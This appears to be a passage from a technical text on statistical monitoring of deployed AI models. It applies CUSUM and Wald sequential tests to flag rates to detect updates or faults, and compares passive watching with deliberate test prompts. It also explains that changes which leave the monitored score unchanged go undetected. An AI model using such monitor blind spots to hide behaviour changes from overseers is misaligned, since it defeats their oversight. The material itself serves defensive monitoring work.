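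For a given threshold, the mean time to false alarm is at least $1/M$ of its value for a single stream, so keeping the same false-alarm rate again requires raising the threshold by at most about $\log M$ nats. Random exploration adds a delay that grows more slowly than the total delay, so the rule is approximately first-order optimal. Kartzman and colleagues prove this only for a change at the start. That is the worst case for CUSUM, but it may not be for a rule that can be sampling the wrong stream when the change occurs.

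A large change is also detected too soon for the optimality to help much. With ten streams, the formula makes every choice random for the first 1,000 observations after the estimated change point. Suppose an operator has ten services, can make a million checks a day in total and accepts one false alarm a month. If the flag rate of one service rises to 10%, dividing the checks evenly detects it in about 1,580 checks. A rule that chooses services at random for the first 1,000 checks can't do much better.

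If the flag rates are known, a simpler rule is to stay with one service while its CUSUM sum is positive and move to the next when the sum resets to zero. On healthy services, this rule produces the same sequence of sums as a single CUSUM, so the threshold doesn't have to rise. Most visits to a healthy service end after one clean output. Detection takes about 340 checks if the change comes just after the monitor has left the affected service.

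### Changes that the score does not show

If a change leaves the distribution of the score unchanged, the scores provide no evidence of it. A CUSUM on that score will raise its next alarm when it would have raised a false alarm anyway, after a month on average. Raising or lowering the threshold makes alarms rarer or more frequent, but they remain unrelated to the change.

Further processing of the same score cannot help, because processing data never increases the divergence, so the operator has to record something else. Suppose half the traffic is medical questions and half is programming, and an update raises the flag rate from 2% to 3.5% on medical questions and lowers it to 0.5% on programming. The overall rate stays at 2%, so the total number of flags gives no evidence of the update. If the monitor also records the subject, each output supplies 0.0064 nats, and a CUSUM designed for this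 pattern detects the update in under three minutes.

### When a deliberate test supplies more evidence

We can compare watching with testing by multiplying the number of observations per day by the nats each supplies. For a rise to 2.2%, a million ordinary outputs a day supply about 99 nats. An answer to a tied prompt, of the kind Chauvin and colleagues look for, supplies 0.69 nats if the change breaks the tie and none if it doesn't. If the tie breaks, 143 such answers a day supply as much information as the million ordinary outputs.

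Testing helps most with requests that are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose users ask about drug doses ten times a day, and the flag rate on those answers rises from 2% to 10%. A CUSUM on these answers alone, set to give one false alarm a month, takes about two and a half days to detect the rise. If the operator sends 1,000 similar test questions a day, detection takes less than two hours.

A test also needs fewer outputs when the operator knows when a change could happen. If the provider releases four updates a month, the operator can run one of Wald's sequential tests after each release and allow each test a 25% chance of a false alarm, which again averages one a month. With a 1% chance of missing the change, such a test needs about 13,000 outputs on average to detect a rise to 2.2%, instead of 70,500. It requires much less evidence because the change can happen at only four points a month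 instead of 30 million. These tests can't detect faults that begin between releases, so the operator still needs a CUSUM for those.
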